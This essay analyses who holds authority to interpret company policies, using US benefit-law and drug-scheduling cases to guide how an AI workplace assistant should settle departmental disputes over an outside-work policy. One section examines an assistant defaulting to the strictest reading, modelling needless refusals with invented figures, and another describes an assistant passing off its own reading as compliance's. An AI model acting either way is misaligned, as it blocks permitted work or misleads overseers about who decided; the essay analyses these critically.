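US employee benefit law separates the job of running a plan from the power to interpret it. The Supreme Court case *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989) concerned a severance plan under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs most benefit plans at private employers. Firestone had sold its five plastics plants to Occidental Petroleum, which rehired most of the roughly 500 salaried employees in the same jobs at the same pay. The plan provided termination pay for employees released because of a "reduction in work force", and six of the rehired employees claimed it. Firestone, which ran the plan, replied that a sale was not a reduction in work force.

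Firestone argued that judges should overturn its reading of the plan only if that reading was arbitrary, because whoever runs a plan inherently has the power to interpret it. The Court disagreed, relying on the law of trusts. If a trust document gives the trustee power to interpret doubtful terms, judges let any reasonable reading by the trustee stand. Otherwise they interpret the document themselves. Firestone's plan gave its administrator no such power, so Firestone's reading deserved no deference. The Court did not decide whether that reading was right.

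The Court also quoted a treatise on trusts to show that neither trustees nor their lawyers determine how far a trustee's powers extend. By the same reasoning, a compliance department could not establish that owning a policy includes interpreting it just by announcing so. The announcement would itself be an interpretation of the policy framework, and compliance would need some other authority to make it binding.

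Firestone and its supporters warned that closer review by judges would raise costs and discourage employers from offering benefits. The Court answered that employers remained free to write a narrower standard of review into their plans. A company can likewise grant interpretive authority over a policy in one sentence. But omitting that sentence means less in a company policy than in a benefit plan. Lawyers who draft benefit plans have known since 1989 that omitting it leads to closer review by judges, while the people who write a policy framework may never have thought about it.

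Another difference is that a judge interprets a benefit plan when the plan gives nobody that power, while a company has no judge on hand. The engineer still needs an answer before the weekend, and the owner is responsible for making the policy work, so it seems reasonable for the assistant to treat the owner's reading as a working answer. But the assistant shouldn't tell legal or HR that ownership alone has settled the argument.

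The Court added that if a plan grants discretion to someone with a conflict of interest, judges must weigh the conflict when deciding whether that person abused that discretion. This would matter if the company had made the sales unit, which has an interest in the distributor, the owner of the outside-work policy. The company would then have chosen a biased interpreter, perhaps without noticing, and should name a different owner.

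### How an assignment can fail

Joint ownership works badly for interpreting policies. At BCIT, some policies need the approval of both the Education Council and the board. This works for new text because the old text stays in place if either refuses. But two owners who read an existing policy differently have no default reading to fall back on. If compliance and HR jointly owned the outside-work policy, they would still disagree about whether an honorarium is pay, and the assistant still wouldn't know which reading to follow.

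Owners also change jobs. If a policy record names a person who then moves from compliance to sales, an assistant that defers to that person will start taking its readings from sales. Warwick tells authors not to name individuals in policies because names quickly go out of date. Policies can easily outlast the people responsible for them, since at both Warwick and Newcastle a policy remains in force after its review date. An owner's published readings should also remain in force after the owner leaves, until a successor changes them.

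Sometimes two policies with different owners cover the same act. Suppose the company also had a policy on honoraria, owned by HR. Such policies often don't conflict. The engineer could ask compliance for approval and also report the fee to HR, and each owner's reading would govern its own policy. But if HR read the honoraria policy as freeing employees from every other approval, it would be deciding how far compliance's policy reaches, which neither owner can settle alone. Newcastle's rule that the higher-ranking document prevails wouldn't resolve this, because it settles conflicts between a policy and a procedure, not between two policies.

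An HR web page about honoraria is not the same as an HR policy. At Newcastle, policies published outside the official library are not authorized, and staff who put policy content on SharePoint or in a knowledge-base article may face disciplinary action. If a company had a similar rule, an assistant that found an old HR page in a search would know not to treat it as authorized policy.

Sometimes an owner informally lets someone else decide, which is harder to notice. In the Sixth Circuit's *Laake v. Western & Southern Financial Group Flexible Benefits Plan* (2023), the plan gave a Benefits Committee the power to decide claims and allowed a separate Benefits Department to "assist" it. Sherry Laake, a former employee, claimed long-term disability benefits, and a court sent her claim back for a new decision. Twelve people then met to consider it. Two belonged to the committee, too few for a quorum,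 and the other ten worked for the department. The denial letter repeatedly described the decision as the department's.

The judges refused to defer to it. They held that assisting a committee does not include deciding in its place, examined the evidence themselves and upheld an award of benefits. Judge Readler dissented on this point, arguing that a company can act only through its employees and that there was no practical reason to distinguish two parts of the same company. Readler would have deferred and upheld the denial.

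Naming one department as interpreter would achieve nothing if departments were interchangeable, although Readler's argument has some appeal in a company where everyone works toward the same ends. The majority replied that the plan gave the committee and the department distinct functions, and that treating them as one would disregard the plan's terms. A company that assigns a policy to compliance has made a similar distinction, and its assistant should respect it.

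An owner can also hold the power to interpret and fail to use it. In the Sixth Circuit's *Shelby County Health Care Corp v. The Majestic Star Casino, LLC* (2009), the plan gave the casino company sole discretion to interpret its terms and expressly denied that discretion to the contractor that processed claims. An employee, Damon Weatherspoon, had more than $400,000 in medical bills after a car crash. The contractor refused to pay because the plan excluded injuries arising from an "illegal act" and Weatherspoon had been driving without a license or insurance. It emailed the final denial letter to the casino company's benefits director for approval on a Friday afternoon and sent the letter on Monday. The record contains no reply from the director.

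The judges concluded that the contractor had made the decision, so they owed the decision no deference. They found "illegal act" ambiguous and ruled for the hospital that had treated Weatherspoon, because there was no evidence that the missing license or insurance had caused the crash.

An AI assistant could easily end up in the contractor's position. Suppose compliance has never considered whether an honorarium counts as pay, and the assistant works out an answer from the policy's wording and presents it as compliance's view. Nobody with the authority to interpret the policy has done so, even if the assistant sends compliance a weekly summary that nobody opens. The assistant should say that the answer is its own and ask compliance for a reading.

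A policy owner can still properly delegate its authority. The Tenth Circuit (2006) held that a plan official with discretion could pass part of that discretion to an independent claims administrator and judges would still defer. The Sixth Circuit found that case different because the casino company had kept the final say for itself and then failed to exercise it.

A department that does not own a policy may still interpret it correctly. Thomson Reuters' *Court applies nondeferential review because insurer improperly delegated discretion* describes a 2019 Ohio case in which an insurer left a decision to another company, although the plan did not allow the insurer to delegate its discretion. The judge gave the decision no deference but upheld it. If HR answers a question that belongs to compliance, the assistant should treat the answer as an argument that compliance might accept.

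### A model clause

A company could avoid most of these problems with a short clause in each policy. For the outside-work policy it might read:

> The Chief Compliance Officer interprets this policy. If that officer is absent or has a personal interest in the question, the Deputy Chief Compliance Officer does. Either may delegate this authority only in writing. An interpretation binds all departments once the interpreter publishes it, with reasons, in the policy library. This authority covers the meaning of the policy's words, not findings of fact, exemptions, amendments or questions of law. Any department may ask the Chief Operating Officer, who approves this policy, to review an interpretation. The interpretation stands during the review. If the General Counsel states in writing that an interpretation may be unlawful, and identifies the law, the company will suspend the interpretation for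 up to ten working days while the General Counsel makes a binding decision on the law.

The first paragraph uses job titles so that the clause still applies after someone resigns. It names one deputy, with the same powers, to avoid the uncertainty in Veritone's policy. The deputy also takes over when the chief compliance officer has a personal interest, for example because a relative runs the distributor.

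When a reading is published, an assistant can confirm that it exists and came from the right person. The requirement to give reasons has a parallel in benefit law. Proskauer's *Third Circuit holds no deference due* describes a case where a pension plan concluded that a participant's new job was in the same "trade or craft" without explaining how it understood those words. The judges declined to defer to the plan because it had not offered an interpretation.

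The limits on scope keep the interpreter from gaining other powers by accident, such as deciding facts or amending the policy.

Disputes go to the chief operating officer, who approved the text and so is well placed to judge whether a reading differs from it. The policy owner's reading stands during the review so that employees have one answer to follow.

In the outside-work example, the assistant would first look in the policy library. If the chief compliance officer has published the reading that paid teaching for a distributor needs approval, the assistant tells the engineer to apply for it. Legal and HR object to how the words are read, so they can take their objections to the chief operating officer. The sales unit's standing approval is outside the interpreter's scope, and the assistant would still need to look for a record of it.

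If all the assistant can find is an email from a junior compliance analyst, no binding reading exists. It should tell the engineer so, send the question to the chief compliance officer, and suggest that the engineer apply for approval anyway. If the company approves the course, the engineer can teach it no matter which reading is right.

Suppose legal raises a new objection, that compliance's reading may be unlawful because the law where the engineer works limits employers' control over what staff do in their own time. This is a claim about the law, so the chief compliance officer can't dismiss it by interpreting the policy. Once the general counsel puts the objection in writing and identifies the law, the assistant should stop telling engineers that they must apply. It can tell them that the requirement is suspended, the date the suspension will end at the latest, and that they may still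 apply voluntarily.

If the general counsel decides the reading is unlawful, compliance has to publish a different one or propose an amendment. If the general counsel finds it lawful, or makes no decision within ten working days, the requirement applies again, and legal's original argument about the word "could" carries no more weight than it did before.

Without these conditions, legal could win any argument about wording by calling it a legal risk. A lawyer's remark in a chat that the reading "raises concerns" would not suspend that reading, although the assistant should pass the remark on to the general counsel. A ten-day suspension does little harm when the rule concerns a weekend course, but in a policy on guards for dangerous machinery, the company might prefer to keep the stricter reading in force while the general counsel decides.

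## Divide the question among departments by subject

A policy owner can have the final say on matters it knows little about. The model clause above avoids this for questions of law by leaving them to the general counsel, and some would assign all other questions by subject too. On this view, no department should own a whole policy. Legal would say what the law requires, HR would settle employment terms and discipline, and compliance would settle controls such as approvals. The business unit would supply the facts about its operations. An AI assistant would split an employee's question into parts, take each part to the department responsible, and combine the answers.

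Dividing a question by subject has the advantage that each department decides only the matters it knows about. The outside-work policy covers pay, conflicts of interest, employment law and dealings with distributors, and one department is unlikely to understand all of them best. A biased department also does less damage when it decides only one part. An assistant can consult four departments about a weekend course with little effort, though a human adviser would find it tedious. IBM's assistant already sorts whole questions by topic, and this approach would extend the sorting to the parts of a question.

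### A medical question and a law enforcement officer

In *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the Supreme Court considered who could decide what counts as medicine. In 1994 Oregon's voters approved a law that lets doctors prescribe a lethal dose of drugs to terminally ill patients who ask for one. The federal Controlled Substances Act of 1970 covers these drugs, and a regulation that the Attorney General issued in 1971 requires every prescription for them to have "a legitimate medical purpose".

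In 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno concluded that the Act did not authorize federal action against Oregon's doctors. Her successor, John Ashcroft, reversed that position in November 2001 with a rule declaring that assisting suicide was not a legitimate medical purpose. Doctors who prescribed drugs for it could lose their federal registration and face prosecution. He had not consulted Oregon or, apparently, anyone outside the Justice Department.

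The Supreme Court ruled six to three against the Attorney General. It agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, and it called the government's view that medicine is an art of healing and can't include hastening death "at least reasonable". That view might have prevailed if the Attorney General had had the authority to interpret the phrase.

But the Act divides the work between two officials. The Attorney General registers doctors and places drugs in five schedules, which determine how strictly the government controls them. The Secretary of Health and Human Services makes the scientific and medical findings. The Attorney General must accept those findings when scheduling a drug and can't control a drug at all if the Secretary recommends against it. The Secretary also determines the proper methods for treating drug addiction. The Court inferred from this that Congress did not want an official without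 medical expertise to make medical judgments. It cited *Martin* for the presumption that Congress gives interpretive power to the body best placed to develop experience and expertise. This time the presumption counted against the enforcer, the Attorney General, although it had favored the enforcer in *Martin*.

The government replied that the decision was legal, not medical. The justices looked at the reasons for the rule instead of the label. Ashcroft's rule and the legal memo supporting it relied on the medical profession's views and on a medical distinction between assisting suicide and giving enough medication to relieve pain. If a department calls a question "legal" or "a controls issue" but its reasons come from another department's field, an assistant should likewise give the label little weight.

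The government also argued that the Attorney General was only interpreting the Justice Department's own regulation. The Court answered that the regulation mostly repeated words from the statute, and that an agency gains no special authority to interpret words by copying them. Company departments often copy wording too, and if compliance pastes a phrase from an HR policy into a guidance page, it gains no special authority over what the phrase means.

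Ashcroft's reading could still have won on its merits without deference, but the Court was not persuaded. It gave the reading less weight because Ashcroft lacked expertise and had not consulted others.

None of this gave the health secretary authority over the question. The Act largely leaves the regulation of medical practice to the states, so Oregon's law stood. Showing that one department shouldn't answer a question doesn't establish which one should. If HR shouldn't decide what conflicts with the company's interests, for example, three other departments may still want to decide it.

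A company can copy this arrangement, but few have anything as detailed to rely on. Congress specified in law that the Secretary's scientific and medical findings bind the Attorney General. Many companies have only department names and some habits. If an assistant at such a company assumes that HR decides every question containing the word "paid", it is guessing at a division of authority that the company hasn't made.

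### Three ways of sharing rules

Some ways of dividing authority are safer than others. In January 1999 two ships collided in Miami's harbor channel. Under an international rule, a ship's pilot who is "in doubt" whether another vessel is doing enough to avoid a collision must give at least five short whistle blasts. Captain John Nitkin, piloting one of the ships, gave none, and the Coast Guard suspended his license.

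The National Transportation Safety Board, which reviews such decisions, reversed the Coast Guard, reasoning that Nitkin had been certain the other ship was not doing enough and so was not in doubt. The Coast Guard thought "doubt" included being sure that the other ship was doing the wrong thing. In *Collins v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2003), the D.C. Circuit extended *Martin*'s logic to the dispute and favored the Coast Guard. But the Navy and the states enforce the same rule, so the judges also had to consider whether shared enforcement weakened the Coast Guard's claim, and they distinguished three arrangements.

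Some statutes, such as the Freedom of Information Act, apply to nearly every agency. Judges interpret these statutes themselves because no agency has special expertise in them, and deferring to every agency would produce multiple readings of the same law. A company rule like "keep accurate records" is similar. Every department applies it, so payroll's reading deserves no special weight in the warehouse.

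Other statutes give specialist agencies overlapping authority. Four agencies administered the federal deposit insurance law, and more than one could be responsible for the same bank. Each had expertise, but a bank might receive conflicting instructions, and the D.C. Circuit said judges may need to interpret these statutes for themselves too. A company's data breach policy is similar if information security, legal and public relations can all give orders to the same employee.

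The collision rules belong to a third group, in which each enforcer has an exclusive domain. The Coast Guard disciplines pilots of US-flagged ships, the Navy disciplines its own officers, and the states discipline pilots of foreign-flagged ships. Deferring to the enforcer's reading is safest here because the enforcer is an expert and nobody has to obey two enforcers. In a company, the plant safety team might interpret the rule on protective clothing for factory staff while the fleet team interprets it for drivers. An assistant only has to find out whether the employee is on the factory staff or is a driver.

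Even then the judges hesitated, because ships under different enforcers meet at sea and "five whistle blasts should mean the same thing". They concluded that the Coast Guard's reading deserved at least some extra weight, though that weight would fall sharply if the enforcers disagreed among themselves. The same concern applies to the label "confidential" on a company document. Legal and engineering could each set handling rules for their own staff, but documents pass between them, and the label is of little use if its meaning changes when they do.

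The judges were considering a strong form of deference to agencies' readings of statutes, which *Loper Bright* has since ended. Their classification is still useful to a company, which can give its departments whatever authority it likes. It also shows a difficulty with dividing a policy by subject. Each pilot has one enforcer because the exclusive domains in *Collins* separate people. If a company divides questions by subject instead, the engineer still has to deal with four departments to teach one course. This is as safe as the arrangement for pilots only if each question belongs to one department and the engineer receives a single combined answer.

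When several agencies administer a statute, some courts refuse all deference and others give an agency's reading less weight (Shami, 2014). *Three Steps Forward*, Shami's paper, proposes that judges choose between agencies by balancing six factors. A judge can do that in a published opinion, which a higher court may review. An assistant that balanced six factors every time an employee asked a question would, in effect, be deciding for itself which department interprets the policy.

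### When expertise and accountability point to different bodies

Dividing by subject favors the department that knows most, but another department may have to answer for the result. *Presidential Control, Expertise, and the Deference Dilemma* (Meazell, 2012) examines this conflict through the plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

Congress had made the Department of Energy responsible for designing and running the site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for licensing it. The department applied for a construction permit in 2008. President Obama later told it to withdraw the application permanently, but the commission's licensing board refused to allow that, and the refusal stood because the commissioners split evenly. The department could claim accountability because it was carrying out an elected president's order, while the commission could claim expertise,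 and Congress had protected its members from dismissal without cause so that they could use that expertise.

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, in a separate opinion in a 2011 case about the withdrawal, called the situation "a mess" and argued that the president's choice should prevail. Meazell objects that this leaves out Congress, which deliberately gave the commission a veto. Under Meazell's approach, a court first studies the statute to find out which body Congress put in charge, then checks that body's reasons. The court considers three other factors only if the statute is unclear: where Congress placed the expertise, which body is better insulated from political pressure, and which uses the more formal procedure.

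Suppose the head of sales has promised the chief executive more training for distributors and will answer for the results, while compliance has the specialists in conflicts of interest. The assistant should first check which department the company has assigned to decide what counts as a conflict. If it is compliance, the chief executive's enthusiasm for training doesn't change that. The comparison with government fails here, because a president can't rewrite a statute, but a chief executive can often reassign a decision in one memo. If that happens, the assistant should follow the memo, but it should treat a sales manager's account of what the chief executive would want as only a secondhand interpretation.

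Specialists can also claim authority over questions that their expertise doesn't settle. Meazell acknowledges research showing that agencies sometimes present policy choices as science, which shields them from criticism and wins more deference from judges. Compliance could do something similar. Its specialists can estimate how likely the course is to cause a conflict, but deciding how large a risk justifies requiring a form is partly a business choice. Meazell would ask which body Congress trusted with the general subject, rather than compare the agencies' knowledge point by point. That keeps arguments short, but it lets specialists make some choices that don't depend on their specialty.

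### The engineer's question in parts

The engineer's question divides into at least six parts.

| Question | Who answers | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does any law affect the approval requirement? | Legal | Legal has raised no point of law |
| Is teaching for an honorarium "paid work"? | HR, as a question about employment terms | No |
| What does the distributor do, and what will the engineer teach? | Sales | The departments agree on the facts |
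| Could the course conflict with the company's interests? | Compliance, as a question about controls | Yes |
| Does a standing approval cover the course? | Sales produces the record, and the company's list of who may approve what shows whether it is valid | Sales says yes but has not yet produced a record |
| What happens if an engineer should have asked and didn't? | HR | The question hasn't come up |

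The policy applies only to outside work that is paid and could also conflict with the company's interests. HR says the teaching doesn't count as paid, so the engineer can teach without approval, even though Compliance's answer about the conflict is accepted.

Legal's view that a conflict is too remote also doesn't count, because it isn't a view about the law. Legal might object that interpreting words is lawyers' work. Nachmany (2024) lends this objection some support, arguing that courts have repeatedly deferred to agencies for expertise that has no bearing on interpreting a statute. HR's experience of running a payroll may likewise be of little help in deciding what "paid" means in a policy on conflicts of interest.

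Suppose the company accepted half of that protest. It lets legal interpret "paid work", as a question of wording, and HR interpret "could conflict", because HR deals with second jobs. Legal says the course is paid work and HR says it could conflict, so the engineer must now ask for approval, even though both departments believe the engineer doesn't need to. The result changed because the company moved two questions to different departments, while everyone's views stayed the same. A similar puzzle arises when departments vote on each question, as a later section explains.

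### When the parts do not separate

The weak point of this division is the phrase "paid work". HR can call it a question about employment terms. Compliance can call it a question about conflicts of interest, since the policy mentions pay because money from outsiders may sway an employee. Both descriptions are fair, and the choice between them determines whether the engineer must ask.

Detailed drafting doesn't prevent such arguments. In *Gonzales*, Justice Scalia, joined in dissent by two colleagues, relied on the same Act to reach the opposite conclusion. The Act lets the Attorney General make rules about the "control" of dispensing drugs. The majority thought this word referred to placing drugs on the schedules. Scalia gave it its ordinary meaning and saw prescriptions as an obvious part of controlling how people obtain drugs. On that reading, the question belonged to the Attorney General.

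A later dispute under the same Act shows how a body that defines a phrase can make another body's expertise irrelevant without contradicting any of its findings. The government can keep marijuana in the strictest schedule only if the drug has no "currently accepted medical use", a phrase that is partly legal and partly medical. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which handles scheduling for the Attorney General, had long applied a test with five requirements to drugs without regulatory approval, including that the drug's chemistry be known and reproducible. Kreit (2026), in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*, points out that this requirement alone ruled marijuana out, because the plant's chemistry varies from strain to strain. Marijuana would have failed the test however much evidence the health department found that it helped patients.

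In 2023 the health department proposed a different test. A drug would pass if health care providers had widespread experience of using it under state programs and credible scientific evidence supported at least one use. The Attorney General asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel which test was right and how far the health department's answer was binding. In *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024), the office concluded that the DEA's test was too narrow and that meeting the health department's test was enough.

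The Office of Legal Counsel then split the phrase into two questions. Whether credible science supports a use is a scientific matter, so the health department's finding binds the DEA. Whether a use is widespread enough to count as "accepted" may depend on factors such as how many states allow it, which takes no medical training to judge. The health department's overall conclusion therefore does not bind the DEA. Even the scientific findings bind only until the DEA formally proposes a rule, because outsiders can then submit contrary evidence that the DEA must consider. After that, the DEA still owes the findings "significant deference" and can't redo the scientific assessment from scratch. The Office considered the timing question close, and the health department had argued that its findings should bind throughout.

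An assistant could treat "paid work" in much the same way. It would accept HR's findings about how the company classifies honoraria and what the engineer's contract says about weekends, but it would take HR's conclusion that the course is not "paid work" under this policy as a recommendation. If sales then produced an invoice showing that the "honorarium" was an hourly teaching fee, HR would have to reconsider its findings.

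Someone still has to draw the overall conclusion. Under the Act the Attorney General does this, and in a company the natural choice is the policy owner. One department then again decides what the phrase means, which gives up part of the original idea, though that department must now accept other departments' findings. If it is compliance, it would probably decide that the course is paid work, and the engineer would have to ask.

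The department with the last word may also gradually take over the other departments' parts of the question. Marks (2025), in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, argues that this has happened under the Act, with law enforcement officials assuming powers that Congress reserved for public health. Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, propose ending the DEA's power to schedule drugs. A company could check for the same problem by having its assistant record which department answered each part of a question. If the record showed that compliance had answered all six of the engineer's questions, the departments would not be dividing them in practice.

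Before asking anyone to settle which department a question belongs to, the assistant should check whether the result would differ between the plausible departments. If the distributor were paying nothing, no department would call the course paid work, and the engineer could go ahead whichever department had authority over the phrase. With the honorarium, HR and compliance would give different answers, so the assistant would be deciding the case if it chose between them.

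The assistant should then ask HR and compliance for their reasons, and separate each department's findings within its own field from its conclusion about what the phrase means. This will often narrow the dispute. HR may have been describing only how payroll records honoraria, with no view on what the outside-work policy is for. If the departments still disagree and the company hasn't given anyone the final say on the phrase, the assistant should take that question to a superior they share. Meanwhile, it can tell the engineer that compliance sees a possible conflict, that the departments disagree about whether an honorarium is pay, and that applying for approval now would avoid waiting for them to agree.

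## Follow the strictest reading, or let legal and compliance overrule the business

An employee who isn't sure whether something needs approval can often ask for it anyway and lose little. Some people would have AI assistants follow a similar rule and choose the cautious option whenever departments disagree. That rule could mean following the strictest reading or letting legal and compliance overrule the business, and the two can give opposite answers.

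Under the strictest-reading rule, the assistant follows whichever reading permits least. Under priority for control functions, it follows legal, compliance and similar departments over the business units, even when their reading permits more. The two rules usually give the same result because business units tend to give the looser readings. But suppose the head of sales thought that teaching for any distributor could conflict with the company's interests, while legal and compliance thought that only teaching for a competitor could. The assistant would then send the engineer to the approval form only under the strictest-reading rule.

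In the outside-work example, compliance's reading is the strictest, so under the strictest-reading rule the engineer must ask. Letting legal and compliance overrule the business doesn't resolve this case, because legal and compliance disagree with each other and sales has no view on the wording.

### Why caution is attractive

A business unit usually gains when a policy permits more. The sales unit gets a grateful distributor this month, while any harm from a conflict of interest may come later and fall on somebody else. Even honest managers may lean toward the reading that suits them. A later section discusses Wells Fargo and Theodore Urban, a brokerage's top lawyer whose advice the business side rejected.

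This is a reason to discount the sales unit's readings, but not to prefer compliance's reading to legal's, since neither of those departments profits from the course.

The case for strictness depends instead on the cost of mistakes. Let p be the chance that the stricter reading is right, H the harm if the company wrongly allows something, and C the cost if it wrongly restricts it. Following the stricter reading is the better bet when

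p × H > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + H).

If an undisclosed conflict would do 50 times as much damage as a needless form, the engineer should fill in the form even if compliance has only a 2% chance of being right. The damage is especially large when nobody can undo it, such as when a competitor has read a customer list.

Scale is another reason for caution, because an assistant that settles on too loose a reading may give it to every engineer who asks.

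### How often the strictest reading is wrong

Each department the assistant consults is another chance for a reading that is too strict. Suppose a policy can require an employee to do nothing, tell a manager or get formal approval, and the right answer is to tell a manager. Four departments read the policy independently, and each reads it correctly in 80% of cases, too strictly in 10% and too loosely in 10%.

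The strictest reading is too strict if even one department's reading is. The chance that all four departments avoid this error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the strictest reading is too strict about 34% of the time. It is too loose only if all four readings are too loose, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01%. The table gives the results for 10,000 questions.

| Departments consulted | Strictest reading too strict | Strictest reading too loose | Strictest reading right |
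|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 1,900 | 100 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 2,710 | 10 | 7,280 |
| 4 | 3,439 | 1 | 6,560 |

Consulting a second department removes 900 loose errors and adds 900 strict ones, which is worthwhile if loose errors do more harm. A third department adds 9 strict errors for every loose one it removes, and a fourth adds 81. A company that wants caution could therefore get most of the benefit by consulting only two departments.

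These figures include questions on which all four departments agree, where the assistant needs no rule. The departments disagree on about 5,900 of the 10,000 questions, and the strictest reading is too strict on about 3,440 of those, or 58%. The rule would therefore be wrong in most of the disputes it is supposed to settle, though always on the cautious side.

Real departments don't make their mistakes independently. They may rely on the same outside law firm, copy the same old memo or ask the same AI model. If all four always gave the same answer, consulting four would be no better than consulting one, and the strictest reading would be too loose 10% of the time. Even occasional reliance on a common source makes loose readings much more likely, while barely reducing overly strict ones. If the departments take their answer from a common source in just 1% of cases, the strictest reading is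 too loose about 11 times in 10,000 instead of once, and it is still too strict about 34% of the time. If they share a source in half of all cases, it is too loose 5% of the time and too strict 22%.

Some departments also tend to read policies too loosely, and others too strictly. A loose department does little damage under this rule, because a stricter reading will normally replace its own, but an overly strict one does a lot. If one of the four departments reads too strictly in 40% of cases and the other three do so in 10%, the strictest reading is too strict 56% of the time. All these percentages are invented, but a company could estimate its own by checking a sample of past answers against the rulings that eventually settled them.

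### Restrictive instructions of uncertain origin

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how the AI developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, contains a rule that seems to support strictness. The rule is that Claude should be more careful with instructions that would unlock behavior it doesn't show by default than with instructions to be more conservative. The version on Anthropic's website in November 2026 has the same wording.

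In their example, a company has built a product on Claude and configured it to allow cursing. A user's message then includes text, supposedly from that company, telling Claude not to curse. Claude can't verify where the text came from, but it can comply, because it would stop cursing even if the user had asked. If following the text would unlock a behavior instead, Claude should give the text no more trust than it gives the user.

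The constitution's rule concerns unverified instructions, not disputes between departments. In the outside-work example, nobody doubts that the two readings came from compliance and legal. The readings conflict, and the rule gives the assistant no reason to think the stricter one is correct.

The rule is more useful when someone relays another department's reading, such as when a sales manager writes that legal cleared these courses last year. The assistant should see legal's own words before it tells anyone to skip the form. If the manager writes that compliance now wants a form for every course, the assistant can pass that on more readily, since any engineer is free to file one.

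The comparison fails when the restriction applies to someone other than the user. For example, a manager might paste in a note, supposedly from HR, that bars the team from taking leave in December. The manager may have no power to cancel other people's leave, so the assistant has as much reason to check this note as it would a note granting permission.

### Needless refusals, vetoes and conflicting duties

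Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they want Claude to avoid refusing reasonable requests because of possible but highly unlikely harms. They also point out that many people send Claude similar messages, so its choices about how to respond are more like policies than individual decisions. Mistakes from being too strict are therefore repeated at scale, just as mistakes from being too loose are. For example, an assistant that wrongly tells one engineer to get approval will probably tell all of them the same thing.

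Compliance has to read even the needless requests, and a real conflict of interest is easier to miss among many harmless ones. Engineers who expect delay may also stop asking, which would leave the company knowing less about their outside work than it would under a looser reading. Some refusals also do irreversible harm, such as wrongly denying an employee emergency leave to see a dying parent.

The strictest-reading rule also gives every department a veto. A department could win even with the unreasonable claim that unpaid football coaching is "outside paid work", because that reading permits the least. A company could prevent this by requiring readings to be reasonable and listing the departments whose readings count. Even then, a listed department would have little reason to argue its case well, because it could win any dispute by being the most cautious. Departments that are blamed for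 violations but not for lost opportunities would be tempted to be overly cautious, a bias in the opposite direction from the sales unit's.

Sometimes there is no strictest reading. The EU's 2019 directive on transparent and predictable working conditions, for example, protects workers who take a second job outside their working hours, although member states may let employers restrict such jobs for objective reasons, including conflicts of interest. Suppose the engineer works in a country with a law like that. Compliance thinks the approval requirement covers any paid work for a business partner, while legal reads it more narrowly because it thinks such a broad requirement would break the law. Compliance's reading is stricter on the engineer, but legal's is stricter on the company. An assistant told to follow the strictest reading would first have to decide whose conduct to restrict, with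 no guidance from the rule.

The same difficulty arises when one department says a policy requires the company to keep an employee's records for an investigation and another says the same policy requires deleting them to protect privacy. Neither keeping nor deleting is stricter in general. It helps to ask which step the company could reverse. It can lock the records and delete them later, but it can't restore them once they are deleted.

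### How much authority control functions have

Companies that put control functions above business units sometimes justify it with the Three Lines Model, a widely used description from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) of who does what in managing risk. The current version dates from July 8, 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, and replaces an earlier IIA position paper.

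Norman Marks quotes the model's definitions in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?* Management, the first line, owns the risks and designs and runs the controls. The second line consists of roles that provide "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge". Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance that the rest is working. Mims (2026) explains in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that internal audit does this without taking on management's responsibilities or decisions, and that the second line supports management.

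In the outside-work example, sales is in the first line and compliance is in the second. Compliance can challenge sales, and sales should have to answer its objections, but this doesn't give compliance the right to make the decision. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a seller of risk management software, suggests that the first line should make decisions and the second should improve their quality. On that view, the model gives more reason to oppose letting compliance overrule the business than to support it.

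The Three Lines Model was probably never meant to settle such questions. *Society Submits Comment Letter on Draft Update to the Three Lines Model* (Morrison, 2026) reports that a society of governance professionals urged the IIA to keep the model conceptual and avoid wording that companies could take as prescriptive. A company can still let its second line overrule the first, but it has to make that rule itself.

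It would also have to say which departments are in the second line. Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* puts HR and legal in the second line of the model's older version, and Hyperproof's *The IIA's New Three Lines Model for Risk Assurance* lists compliance and legal there. Between them, these lists put three of the engineer's four departments in the same line. The 2026 version gives no examples, and Norman Marks complains that its definition is now so broad that functions like information security and finance seem to belong to both lines. An assistant couldn't tell from the model alone whether HR should prevail over sales.

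### Official guidance on independence

US prosecutors consider a company's compliance program when they decide whether to charge the company and what penalty to seek. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists questions they may ask, including whether the program is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". In 2017 the Department of Justice already asked how compliance compared with other functions in rank, pay and access to decision-makers, and whether it reported directly to anyone on the board. The 2024 version also includes a question about where compliance is housed within the company, and mentions the legal department as one possibility. It doesn't prescribe an answer, because prosecutors judge each company individually.

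The 2024 version still guided those assessments in spring 2026, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance for judging compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". The department uses that term for advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026). The term could well include the models behind a workplace assistant.

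The inspector general of the US health department goes further on separating compliance from legal. Its *General Compliance Program Guidance*, published in November 2023 for health care organizations, recommends that the compliance officer report to the chief executive or the board. The officer should not lead or report to the legal department, or give the organization legal advice. The guidance is voluntary, but the reason for the separation applies in other industries too, because compliance has to look for problems that may be awkward for the company's lawyers to defend.

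Neither agency's guidance gives compliance the last word on what a policy means. Independence lets compliance state its reading without fear and take it to the board if managers ignore it. But if a company's assistant let a sales manager's reading replace compliance's without telling compliance, a prosecutor could reasonably doubt that the program was "empowered". The assistant would avoid that problem by reporting the disagreement to compliance, even if the company had given sales the final decision.

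### When legal and compliance disagree

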